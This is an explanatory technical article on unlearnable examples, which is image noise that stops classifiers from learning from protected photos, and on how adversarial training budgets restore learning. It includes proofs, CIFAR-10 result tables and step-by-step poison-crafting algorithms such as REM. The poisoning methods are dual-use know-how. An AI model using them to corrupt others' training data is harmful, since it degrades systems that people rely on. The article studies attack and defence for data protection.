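# Robust unlearnable examples: how poison budgets and adversarial-training budgets decide whether a model can learn

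## Unlearnable data, adversarial training and the two budgets

Unlearnable examples are training data, usually images, with added noise too faint for a person to notice. A model trained on them does badly on ordinary images, even though the training labels are correct. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea under that name in *Unlearnable Examples*. Their motivating case was a person who posts selfies and does not want a company to train a face-recognition system on them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that lawsuits and regulation mostly respond after a developer has used the material. The noise, by contrast, has to be added before the owner shares the image.

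*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses timing and aim to distinguish several related techniques that also tamper with data. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly at test time to make a trained model err. A backdoor is a trigger hidden in training data, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model already trained on them. The closest relative of unlearnable data is availability poisoning, which uses much the same technique for a different purpose, corrupting a training set to lower the model's overall accuracy.

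Adversarial training, the main countermeasure to unlearnable data, predates the noise it is used against. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it its standard form, in which the model trains at every step on the worst small alteration of each input. The method was meant to produce models that withstand adversarial examples, but it also often restores the accuracy lost to unlearnable data. Whether it does depends heavily on the size of the noise and the size of the alterations used in training.

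### The protector and the trainer

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a short game between the party that adds the noise, here called the protector, and the party that trains on the released data, here called the trainer. The protector starts with a clean dataset and shifts each input by no more than a fixed budget, leaving the labels unchanged. The trainer then fits a model to the result. The protector wants the model's error on clean data to be high, and the trainer wants it to be low.

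The protector acts first and only once. Huang and colleagues assume that nobody can revise an image after its release, so the trainer has time to study the data and can use countermeasures that did not exist when the protector chose the noise. Each side also lacks some information about the other. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the protector knows neither the architecture nor the training routine that the trainer will use. The trainer normally sees the altered images without the originals, and so has to guess how large the noise is.

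Most experiments alter every training image, and their results depend heavily on this. Huang and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with ResNet-18, a standard image network. When they left a fifth of the images clean, the network reached about 87% accuracy on clean test images. Training on that clean fifth alone gave 84.30%, so the altered images added little but didn't stop the network from learning from the clean ones.

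Written as mathematics, the protector's aim has one optimisation inside another. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The protector looks for noise $\delta_i$ for each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i).$$

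The expectation is taken over clean data. The protector would have to differentiate through an entire training run to improve the noise by a single step. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable for neural networks. Every practical method therefore solves an easier problem, so the failure of one noise does not prove that no better noise exists within the same budget.

Papers use conflicting names for the protector and the trainer, so a claim that "the defence fails" can mean opposite things. Huang and colleagues call the protector the "defender". *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) does too, and calls the trainer the "attacker". Tao and colleagues call the protector the "attacker" and the trainer the "defender". Fowl and colleagues call the protector the "poisoner" and the trainer the "victim". *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating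 Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes image transformations that undo the noise as attacks in one passage and as defences in another.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

A colour image stores three values for every pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 values. The usual measure of noise is the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value:

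$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|.$$

Software commonly rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. Under a budget of 8/255, each value can shift up or down by as much as 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can shift that far at once.

The figure of 8/255 is a convention. Huang and colleagues took it from earlier research on adversarial examples as a change too small for people to see, and they allowed 16/255 for ImageNet's larger images. Budgets are comparable only when they use the same norm, and some protectors use a different one. Liu and colleagues list two established kinds of noise with a budget of 1 in the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. That budget allows a change of about 4.6/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, or a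 change from 0 to 255 in a single value.

The poison budget $\varepsilon_p$ is the most the protector may change any value, and the training budget $\varepsilon_a$ is the largest perturbation the trainer uses in adversarial training.

### Projected gradient descent and the trainer's objective

Both parties need to find a perturbation that pushes the loss up or down without leaving the budget. Both generally use projected gradient descent (PGD). Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, write it with a switch $c$ for the direction. For the maximum norm the rule is

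$$\delta^{(k)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k-1)}+c\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k-1)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient's sign at each pixel value shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The rule uses only this sign and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$, towards higher loss when $c=+1$ and towards lower loss when $c=-1$. Clipping then resets any value that has moved beyond the budget to the nearest limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 (out of 255) with seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point. A value that starts at its original level and keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

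PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but acknowledge that isolated worse points may exist. This matters for theory because proofs about adversarial training usually assume the exact worst case, which experiments only approximate.

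With the search in hand, the trainer's problem on released images $x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$ is

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'+\delta_i^a),y_i\big).$$

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD to raise the loss, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Setting $\varepsilon_a=0$ gives standard training. Tao and colleagues call the expected loss on unperturbed inputs the natural risk, and the expected loss at the worst perturbation within a budget the adversarial risk. Adversarial training aims to minimise the adversarial risk. The trainer recomputes the perturbations as the model changes, whereas the protector's noise is fixed at release. This recomputation takes a lot of computation, since seven PGD steps add seven gradient calculations to every weight update.

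### Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it

Huang and colleagues replaced the protector's intractable problem with one in which both optimisations pull the same way:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

To make error-minimising noise (EM), the protector trains a source model on the noisy CIFAR-10 images for ten steps, then runs PGD with $c=-1$ on every image to reduce the loss further, and repeats the process. When each image has its own noise, the loop ends once the source model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images. The protector then discards the model and releases the images.

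Training changes the weights along the gradient of the loss, and an example whose loss is already close to zero produces hardly any gradient. If the noise lowers the loss in advance, the model should have next to "nothing" to learn from the image, as Huang and colleagues put it. At a poison budget of 8/255, EM cut the clean-test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

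Fowl and colleagues went in the opposite direction and got a stronger effect. They trained a reference model on clean data, froze its weights $\theta^*$, and looked for noise that raises its loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

These poisons are ordinary adversarial examples, made with 250 PGD steps and released under their correct labels. A new ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training images but scored only 6.25% on clean test images, which is worse than guessing. Halving the poison budget to 4/255 raised the clean test score to 40.14%.

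Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise contains real features of the wrong class. Noise that makes the reference model mistake a dog for a cat puts cat features into a picture labelled "dog". A new model learns that those features mean "dog" and then misclassifies clean pictures of cats. To test this, they relabelled the poisoned images with the classes that the reference model had wrongly assigned to them. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the poisoned images did contain useful features, but their original labels didn't match those features.

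Adversarial-example poisons count against the argument from low loss. They start with a high loss on the reference model, and a new model trains on them without difficulty but still fails on clean images. Poisons evidently don't need a low loss at release. Both kinds of noise add patterns to the training images that predict the label there but not in clean images. There is a separate dispute about whether such noise works because a linear classifier could predict the labels from it.

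Huang and colleagues had tried noise that raises the loss, using 20 PGD steps, and found that separate noise for each image did not stop learning. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and that of Fowl and colleagues to the number of steps. That is probably a large part of it, but Fowl and colleagues also simulated data augmentation while making their noise.

Noise can also be sample-wise or class-wise. Sample-wise noise has a separate pattern for each image, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 patterns. Class-wise noise uses one pattern for all images of a class, so it needs only ten. Class-wise patterns are easier to make, and because each one marks its class directly, even random patterns work to some extent. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, a model trained on random class-wise noise improved until about the fifteenth pass through the data and then got worse,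 so a trainer could avoid the damage by stopping early. Stopping early did not help against class-wise EM noise, which left a ResNet-18 at 16.42% accuracy. However, a repeated pattern is easier to discover. Random sample-wise noise does very little, and Fowl and colleagues measured 90.52% accuracy with it.

### When learning counts as blocked or restored

Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on unpoisoned data. On clean CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% from standard training and 87.3% from adversarial training. The drop can be far larger on harder data; Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a larger network on ImageNet. A trainer who uses adversarial training on poisoned images therefore loses accuracy whether or not the noise has any effect.

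The fair comparison is therefore with the clean reference accuracy, which is the accuracy on clean test images after the same training procedure on unpoisoned data. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, report it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several adversarial-training budgets, alongside results for poisons with a budget of 8/255.

| Training budget | Clean reference accuracy (%) | Trained on EM (%) | Trained on adversarial-example poisons (%) |
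|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 52.81 | 22.48 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 84.29 | 88.14 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.42 | 85.48 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 84.57 | 82.70 |

Liu and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criterion for unlearnability, so any cut-off is chosen for convenience. Here, we count learning as restored when accuracy comes within three percentage points of the clean reference, and as blocked when accuracy stays below half the reference. Anything between is partial, and is best reported as the gap in accuracy. By this standard, both poisons block learning under standard training, and adversarial training at 6/255 or 8/255 restores it. At 2/255, the adversarial-example poisons still block learning, while EM blocks it only partially.

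With EM at a training budget of 8/255, the model ends 9.88 points below standard training on clean data. Adversarial training accounts for 9.35 of those points, and the remaining 0.53 is the gap between the model and the clean reference.

Early papers often failed to separate the accuracy lost to the noise from the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Huang and colleagues reported about 85% after adversarial training on their noise, compared it with 94.95% for standard training on clean images, and concluded that the noise still did significant damage. Fowl and colleagues granted that adversarial training works against their poisons, but they compared 83.01% with 94.56% in their results table and concluded that no defence had effectively recovered the clean accuracy. Adversarial training on clean images reaches only about 85%, and against that reference most of the apparent damage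 in both cases disappears. A protector may still welcome a loss of nine points, but the noise causes it only by making the trainer switch to a procedure that lowers accuracy even on clean images.

The loss of clean accuracy also limits how large a training budget the trainer can use. Dang and colleagues say that matching the strength of the noise lowers clean accuracy in proportion, and the clean column above agrees, falling by roughly 1.2 points for each 1/255. Beyond that range accuracy falls faster. Liu and colleagues' clean reference drops by 20 points between 8/255 and 16/255, from 80.59% to 60.15%. Their 80.59% is also well below the 85.10% that Zhu and colleagues report at the same training budget, because the reference also depends on the network and the training schedule. A poisoned result of 82% would look like slight damage against Zhu and colleagues' reference but an improvement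 against Liu and colleagues', so comparisons are reliable only within a single experiment.

### The question

Suppose the protector changes a pixel value from 120 to 128. A trainer with a budget of 8/255 guards against every value from 120 to 136, including the original, while a trainer with 4/255 covers only 124 to 132 and misses it. The adversarial-example poisons in the table already fail when the training budget is half the poison budget, although the pixel example suggests that the two would have to be equal. Other noise may withstand larger training budgets, such as the robust error-minimising noise that Fu and colleagues designed to lower the loss of adversarial training itself. The question is which pairs of $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_a$ block learning for each kind of noise, and whether a proof or only a measurement supports the answer.

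## The case that adversarial training restores learning when its budget matches the poison's

Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial training only against their own noise, to see whether the noise would still work. Tao and colleagues studied adversarial training as a defense for the trainer. They argued that it works against any noise within a known poison budget, including noise not yet invented, and offered a proof and experiments on six kinds of poison. They also stressed that adversarial training lets the trainer keep the data, whereas filtering out altered images leaves nothing to train on if the protector has altered every image.

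### The original lies inside the trainer's ball

The proof is short. Take a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and its released version $x'$. The protector moves each value by at most $\varepsilon_p$, so $\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p$. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original also lies within $\varepsilon_p$ of the released image. If the training budget is at least as large, the original is one of the points over which the trainer maximises the loss, and its own loss cannot exceed the maximum:

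$$\ell(f(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ell(f(x'+\delta),y)\qquad\text{if }\varepsilon_a\ge\varepsilon_p.$$

The trainer never learns which point in the ball is the original, and doesn't need to. Averaging both sides over the data gives Theorem 1 of Tao and colleagues:

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,\mathcal D)\ \le\ \mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal D}),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of clean data and $\hat{\mathcal D}$ the distribution of poisoned data. The natural risk on clean data is at most the adversarial risk on poisoned data. A trainer who lowers the adversarial risk therefore lowers a ceiling on the error that matters.

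Tao and colleagues express the limit on the noise as an ∞-Wasserstein ball around $\mathcal D$. This ball contains every distribution that can be reached from $\mathcal D$ by moving each example at most $\varepsilon$ without changing its label. The proof assumes nothing else about the noise. It holds for every model and loss, and in any norm, provided that both budgets use the same norm.

Tao and colleagues also show in the theorem that a model's adversarial risk on the poisoned data equals its highest natural risk over all the distributions that could have been the clean one. A trainer who knows only the released data and the poison budget can't prove a smaller bound on the model's clean risk, because the bound is exact for at least one of those distributions.

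### One strong feature and many weak ones

To find out what adversarial training changes inside a model, Tao and colleagues study a two-class problem they can solve by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d$ weak features with the much smaller mean $\eta y$ and the same standard deviation. The mean vector is therefore $y\mu$, where $\mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta)$. A single weak feature hardly helps predict the label, but thousands together help a great deal. The weak features are also non-robust, because a shift of $2\eta$ reverses the sign of each one's mean.

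A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Its accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|w\|$ the Euclidean norm. With unlimited data, the best weights for standard training equal the mean vector of the training data.

Let $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, so that $d\eta^2=1$. Standard training on clean data gives $w=\mu$ and an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt2)$, or 92.1%. The protector then uses a budget of $2\eta=0.02$ to move every weak feature towards the wrong class, which changes the weak means from $0.01$ to $-0.01$. Standard training on the poisoned data gives $w=(1,-0.01,\dots,-0.01)$. On clean data, the strong feature contributes 1 to $w\cdot\mu$ and the weak features together contribute $-1$, so accuracy falls to $\Phi(0)$,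 or 50%. With 40,000 weak features, the ratio $w\cdot\mu/\|w\|$ is $(1-4)/\sqrt5=-1.34$ and accuracy falls to 9.0%, compared with 98.7% for a model trained on clean data.

The protector can also push the weak features towards the right class, raising their means to $0.03$. A standard model then relies on them too heavily, but this does less harm than pushing them towards the wrong class. Accuracy at 10,000 features is 89.7%. It is lowest at about 1,100 features, where it is 82.7%, compared with 85.4% for clean training. Tao and colleagues prove that wrong-class noise always does more damage than right-class noise in this setting.

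Against a linear classifier, the worst perturbation moves every feature by $\varepsilon_a$ in the direction that its weight makes harmful. The best robust weights are therefore the training means $m_j$, each shrunk towards zero by the training budget:

$$w_j=\mathrm{sign}(m_j)\,\max(|m_j|-\varepsilon_a,\,0).$$

Tao and colleagues work out the case of equal budgets, $\varepsilon_a=2\eta$, and the same calculation applies to other budgets. With 10,000 weak features and a poison budget of 0.02, the calculation gives the following accuracies on clean data.

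| Training budget | Clean reference accuracy (%) | Trained on wrong-class noise (%) | Trained on right-class noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 92.1 | 50.0 | 89.7 |
| 0.005 | 91.0 | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| 0.01 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.02 (equal to the poison budget) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

At equal budgets, adversarial training removes the reversed weak features and leaves the strong one, which alone gives $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ accuracy however many weak features there are. Adversarial training on clean data also removes the weak features and reaches 84.1%, so the wrong-class noise does not lower accuracy any further. Adversarial training does better with right-class noise than on clean data, because the noise enlarges the weak features enough that shrinking does not remove them. At equal budgets, they shrink back to exactly their original size, $0.03-0.02=0.01$.

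Adversarial training with half the poison's budget is enough to defeat wrong-class noise here. The first 0.01 of the noise cancels the true signal in each weak feature. Only the remaining 0.01 misleads the model, so the trainer needs a budget of just 0.01.

The recovery depends on a feature too strong for the protector to reverse. If the classes differed only in weak features, a trainer with a matching budget would have nothing to learn from, on either poisoned or clean data. Tao and colleagues also restrict the robust model to linear classifiers, because the non-linear problem is much harder.

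### Six poisons on CIFAR-10

The experiments use poisons modelled on these two directions. P1 is sample-wise noise that makes a reference model predict a particular wrong class, which is the same for all images that share a label. P2 is sample-wise noise that makes the reference model more confident of the right class, much like EM but with a fixed source model. P3 and P4 are their class-wise versions, and P5 is a random pattern for each class. The sixth poison, L2C, is an earlier method by Feng and colleagues that trains a separate network to generate the noise. L2C took about five days of computation, while each of the others took less than 40 minutes.

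Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each poisoned version of CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8/255 and seven PGD steps per update. They also tried adding uniform random noise of the same size to the images during training.

| Poison | Standard training (%) | Training with random noise (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Difference from clean reference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | 0 |
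| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | −2.34 |
| P1 (sample-wise, wrong class) | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | −1.00 |
| P2 (sample-wise, right class) | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | +1.56 |
| P3 (class-wise, wrong class) | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | +1.19 |
| P4 (class-wise, right class) | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | −2.00 |
| P5 (class-wise, random) | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | −0.61 |

By the three-point standard, adversarial training restores learning from all six. The most striking case is P3, on which standard training does worse than guessing but adversarial training reaches 86.37% accuracy. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about a point may be chance. However, training on P2 beats the clean reference under all three kinds of adversarial training that Tao and colleagues tried, as the Gaussian model predicts for right-class noise.

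Random noise adds about two points at most, except against P5. It covers the same ball, but in 3,072 dimensions a random perturbation almost never aligns with the pattern the protector added. The proof requires the maximum over the ball, so an average is not enough.

The two other kinds of adversarial training were GAIRAT, which gives some examples more weight than others, and FAT, which stops the search for a perturbation early. They came within three points of their own clean references in ten of twelve cases. The exceptions were FAT against the class-wise poisons P3 and P4, where it fell short by 3.04 and 3.21 points. Stopping the search early leaves part of the ball uncovered, which could explain the shortfall, but a single run isn't enough to tell.

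Tests on other networks and images also suggest that adversarial training restores learning, but they are harder to judge. On a small two-class ImageNet subset with a budget of 0.1, about 25/255, standard training on the poisons reached between 48% and 84% accuracy, and adversarial training reached between 84% and 93%. Tao and colleagues compare these results with 96% for standard training on clean data, but don't report a result for adversarial training on clean data. The test set also has only 100 images, so each image changes accuracy by one percentage point.

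A separate experiment varied the training budget while holding the poison budget at 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. Accuracy was highest at a training budget of about 0.4 for P3 and P4 and about 0.25 for P1 and P2, while about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the damage from P5. Larger budgets reduced accuracy slightly. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on any data, so the best budget balances undoing the noise against that loss, which alone can make it smaller than the poison budget. The Gaussian model fits P1 well, where half the poison budget is enough, but it predicts that the best training budget for right-class noise equals the poison budget, and P2 needed only half.

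The shape of the trainer's perturbation ball matters too. Tao and colleagues used a dataset that stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half predicts the label. A standard model relies only on the digit. For example, a VGG-16 scored 99.9% on matching pairs and 49.1% when the digits were random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 over the whole image, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and got 51.6% with random digits. That budget is too small to turn one digit into the other. Tao and colleagues let the digit half change by the full range of 1 and kept the photograph fixed, and accuracy with random digits rose to 91.2%. However, they knew where the misleading pattern was, and a trainer who faces real poisons usually doesn't.

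### How much error the bound allows

If the loss only records whether the model errs, Theorem 1 implies that clean accuracy is at least the model's robust accuracy on the poisoned distribution, meaning the share of inputs it classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the training budget. The theorem also covers the case where the protector adds no noise. The lower bound is then the ordinary robust accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, which researchers have measured for years, mostly with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

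Robust accuracy is about 50% for a network of roughly the size that Tao and colleagues used. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% for the closely related PreActResNet-18. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averages 98 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The top model there comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure for a transformer, ViT-L/2.

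| Model, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, the floor (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, in *Robust Alignment* | 81.11 | 50.09 | 31.02 |
| Average of 98 models, from Bunzel | 87.49 | 53.44 | 34.05 |
| Top of RobustBench | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |
| ViT-L/2, from Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 | 20.79 |

Even for the strongest of these models, the theorem allows an error of 25% on clean data, about six times the model's actual error. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Bunzel's average robust accuracy is 32.12%, so the bound would allow the typical model to get about two thirds of clean images wrong.

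The theorem therefore can't explain the results in the table of six poisons. For a ResNet-18, it supports a clean-accuracy floor of around 50%, but accuracy in the experiments was 83% to 87%. Adversarial risk counts an image as wrong if any point in the ball fools the finished model. The original image is one point in that ball, fixed before the model existed, and it rarely fools the model. Unlike on photographs, clean and adversarial risk are almost equal in the Gaussian model. The standard Gaussian model trained on wrong-class noise has 50.0% clean accuracy against a floor of 49.4%, and the robust one has 84.1% against 83.6%.

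The best robust accuracies would also be hard for a trainer with poisoned data to reach, because they depend on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A trainer who could generate good clean images would have little need for the protected ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, it reached 56.85% robust accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 73.77% when they used nine generated images for every real one.

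Measured robust accuracy is also an optimistic estimate of the floor, since a stronger attack might find errors that the tested attacks missed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one model's robust accuracy at 8/255 as 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A guarantee requires a proof about the network itself, and Tao and colleagues suggest certified training methods to provide one. These methods greatly reduce accuracy. A small network from 2020 on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

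So far the protector has added nothing. Noise can push the floor lower, since the trainer's ball is centred on the released image. In the earlier pixel example, the trainer's range ends at 136, which is 16 away from the original value. In general,

$$\mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal D};\varepsilon_a)\ \le\ \mathcal R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\mathcal D;\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p).$$

With both budgets at 8/255, a trainer who has not seen the noise is therefore guaranteed the robust accuracy that a model could reach on clean data at 16/255. The same 2025 paper reports 32.13% under AutoAttack at 12/255 for a network much larger than a ResNet-18, and that network's accuracy at 16/255 can only be lower.

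### From the training images to new ones

Theorem 1 is about distributions, whereas the trainer has a finite set of images. A version for the training set holds exactly, by the same argument:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ell(f(x_i'+\delta),y_i).$$

A network that fits the released images robustly must also classify their originals correctly, even though the trainer has never seen them. But the protector's success depends on the network's accuracy on new images, which the inequality doesn't cover. Adversarial training generalises poorly even under favourable conditions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks when the trainer first lowers the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues. A low adversarial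 loss on 50,000 training images is therefore weak evidence of a low adversarial risk in the population.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on generalisation and call for an analysis of the robust generalisation error. They also assume that the poisoned images come from some underlying distribution. This assumption fits class-wise noise, because the protector could alter any new image of a dog in the same way. It fits sample-wise noise less well when the protector optimises the noise for one particular set of images, because doing so produces no rule for altering new ones. Even at equal budgets, a protector might therefore raise the adversarial risk itself or make the network learn something from the poisoned images that doesn't carry over to new ones.

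### Training budgets above and below the poison budget

If the trainer overestimates $\varepsilon_p$, the inequality still holds, but the maximum runs over a larger set and can only grow. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that robust accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 76.14% at a budget of 2/255 to 42.43% at 8/255 and 32.13% at 12/255, with each model trained and attacked at the same budget. If the protector used only 2/255, a trainer who guesses 12/255 has a valid guarantee of about 32%, when a correct guess would have supported one of about 76%.

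Part of this is only slack in the lower bound on accuracy. In the Gaussian model with wrong-class noise, raising the training budget from 0.02 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 83.6% to 69.1%, but accuracy stays at 84.1% because the classifier already uses only the strong feature. The rest is a real loss of clean accuracy as the training budget grows, from 89.02% at 2/255 to 71.12% at 12/255 in the 2025 paper.

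If the trainer underestimates $\varepsilon_p$, the original may lie outside the ball, and the inequality no longer follows. The model might still classify the original correctly, since its errors need not begin just outside the ball. Training with half the poison budget was enough against the adversarial-example poisons that Zhu and colleagues measured, and for P1 and P2 in the Euclidean tests. These results show that a matching budget, though sufficient for the guarantee, is often larger than a trainer needs in practice.

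Whether a training budget smaller than the poison budget can restore learning depends on the data as well as on the two budgets. In the Gaussian model with wrong-class noise, a training budget of a quarter of the poison budget yields 67.2% accuracy with 10,000 weak features, a partial recovery. With 40,000 weak features and the same budgets, accuracy is 23.8% against a clean reference of 98.3%, and the noise blocks learning.

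## The case that noise can outlast adversarial training with a smaller budget

In the Gaussian model with 40,000 weak features, noise that was not designed to withstand adversarial training still blocked learning when the adversarial-training budget was a quarter of the poison budget. On real images, however, error-minimizing noise (EM) fails when the training budget is half the poison budget. Fu and colleagues investigated why and then designed noise to account for adversarial training.

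### Adversarial training brings the loss back up

EM noise brings the loss close to zero at the released image. Adversarial training first moves each image to the point within the training budget where the loss is highest, and the loss there can still be large.

Fu and colleagues recorded the training loss on clean and EM-treated CIFAR-10 images at several training budgets. EM lowered the loss much less under adversarial training than under standard training. As the budget grew, its loss curve eventually matched the one for clean images. They concluded that EM fails because it can't keep the adversarial loss low.

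The curves show that the loss and the learning recover together, but they don't show that one causes the other, and adversarial-example poisons work without a low loss. Still, the result gave Fu and colleagues the goal of making noise that keeps the loss low even at the worst point the trainer can find.

### Robust error-minimising noise

Their robust error-minimising noise (REM) comes from three nested optimisations:

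$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\ \max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le\hat\varepsilon_a}\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\delta_i^a),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon_a$ is the training budget the protector expects, and $t$ is a random transformation of the image. The innermost maximisation imitates the trainer's search for the worst perturbation, the middle minimisation chooses noise that keeps the resulting loss low, and the outer minimisation trains the source model.

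The method includes transformations because trainers routinely flip and crop images at random. For CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues pad each image by four pixels on every side and cut out a random 32-by-32 square, so the noise can end up four pixels away from where the protector put it. Averaging the loss over such transformations favours noise that still works after a shift. Researchers first used this technique, called expectation over transformation, to make adversarial examples withstand small changes to the image.

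For each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give every image some initial noise.
2. Draw five random transformations. For each, run ten PGD steps to find the perturbation within $\hat\varepsilon_a$ that raises the loss most.
3. Average the gradients of the loss at those five points, move every noise value by $\varepsilon_p/5$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the result to $\varepsilon_p$.
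4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise has moved ten times.
5. Draw one more transformation, find the worst perturbation again, and update the source model's weights on the perturbed images.

After 5,000 batches, the protector freezes the source model and uses it to compute the final noise for each image. The method is approximate because step 3 treats the perturbations from step 2 as fixed, although they would change as the noise changes.

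REM needs 561 gradient calculations per batch, while EM needs 11. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues spent 22.6 hours training the REM source model on one graphics processor, compared with 0.4 hours for EM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, REM took 51.2 hours and EM took 3.9 hours on four processors.

### Why the poison budget has to be larger

As Tao and colleagues showed, a trainer whose budget at least matches the poison budget can always reach the original image, here with the perturbation $\delta^a=-\delta$. No noise can then bring the worst loss below the clean loss:

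$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}\ \max_{\|\delta^a\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a}\ell(f(x+\delta+\delta^a),y)\ \ge\ \ell(f(x),y)\qquad\text{if }\varepsilon_p\le\varepsilon_a.$$

If the poison budget is larger, the cancellation is incomplete, and noise can lower the worst loss.

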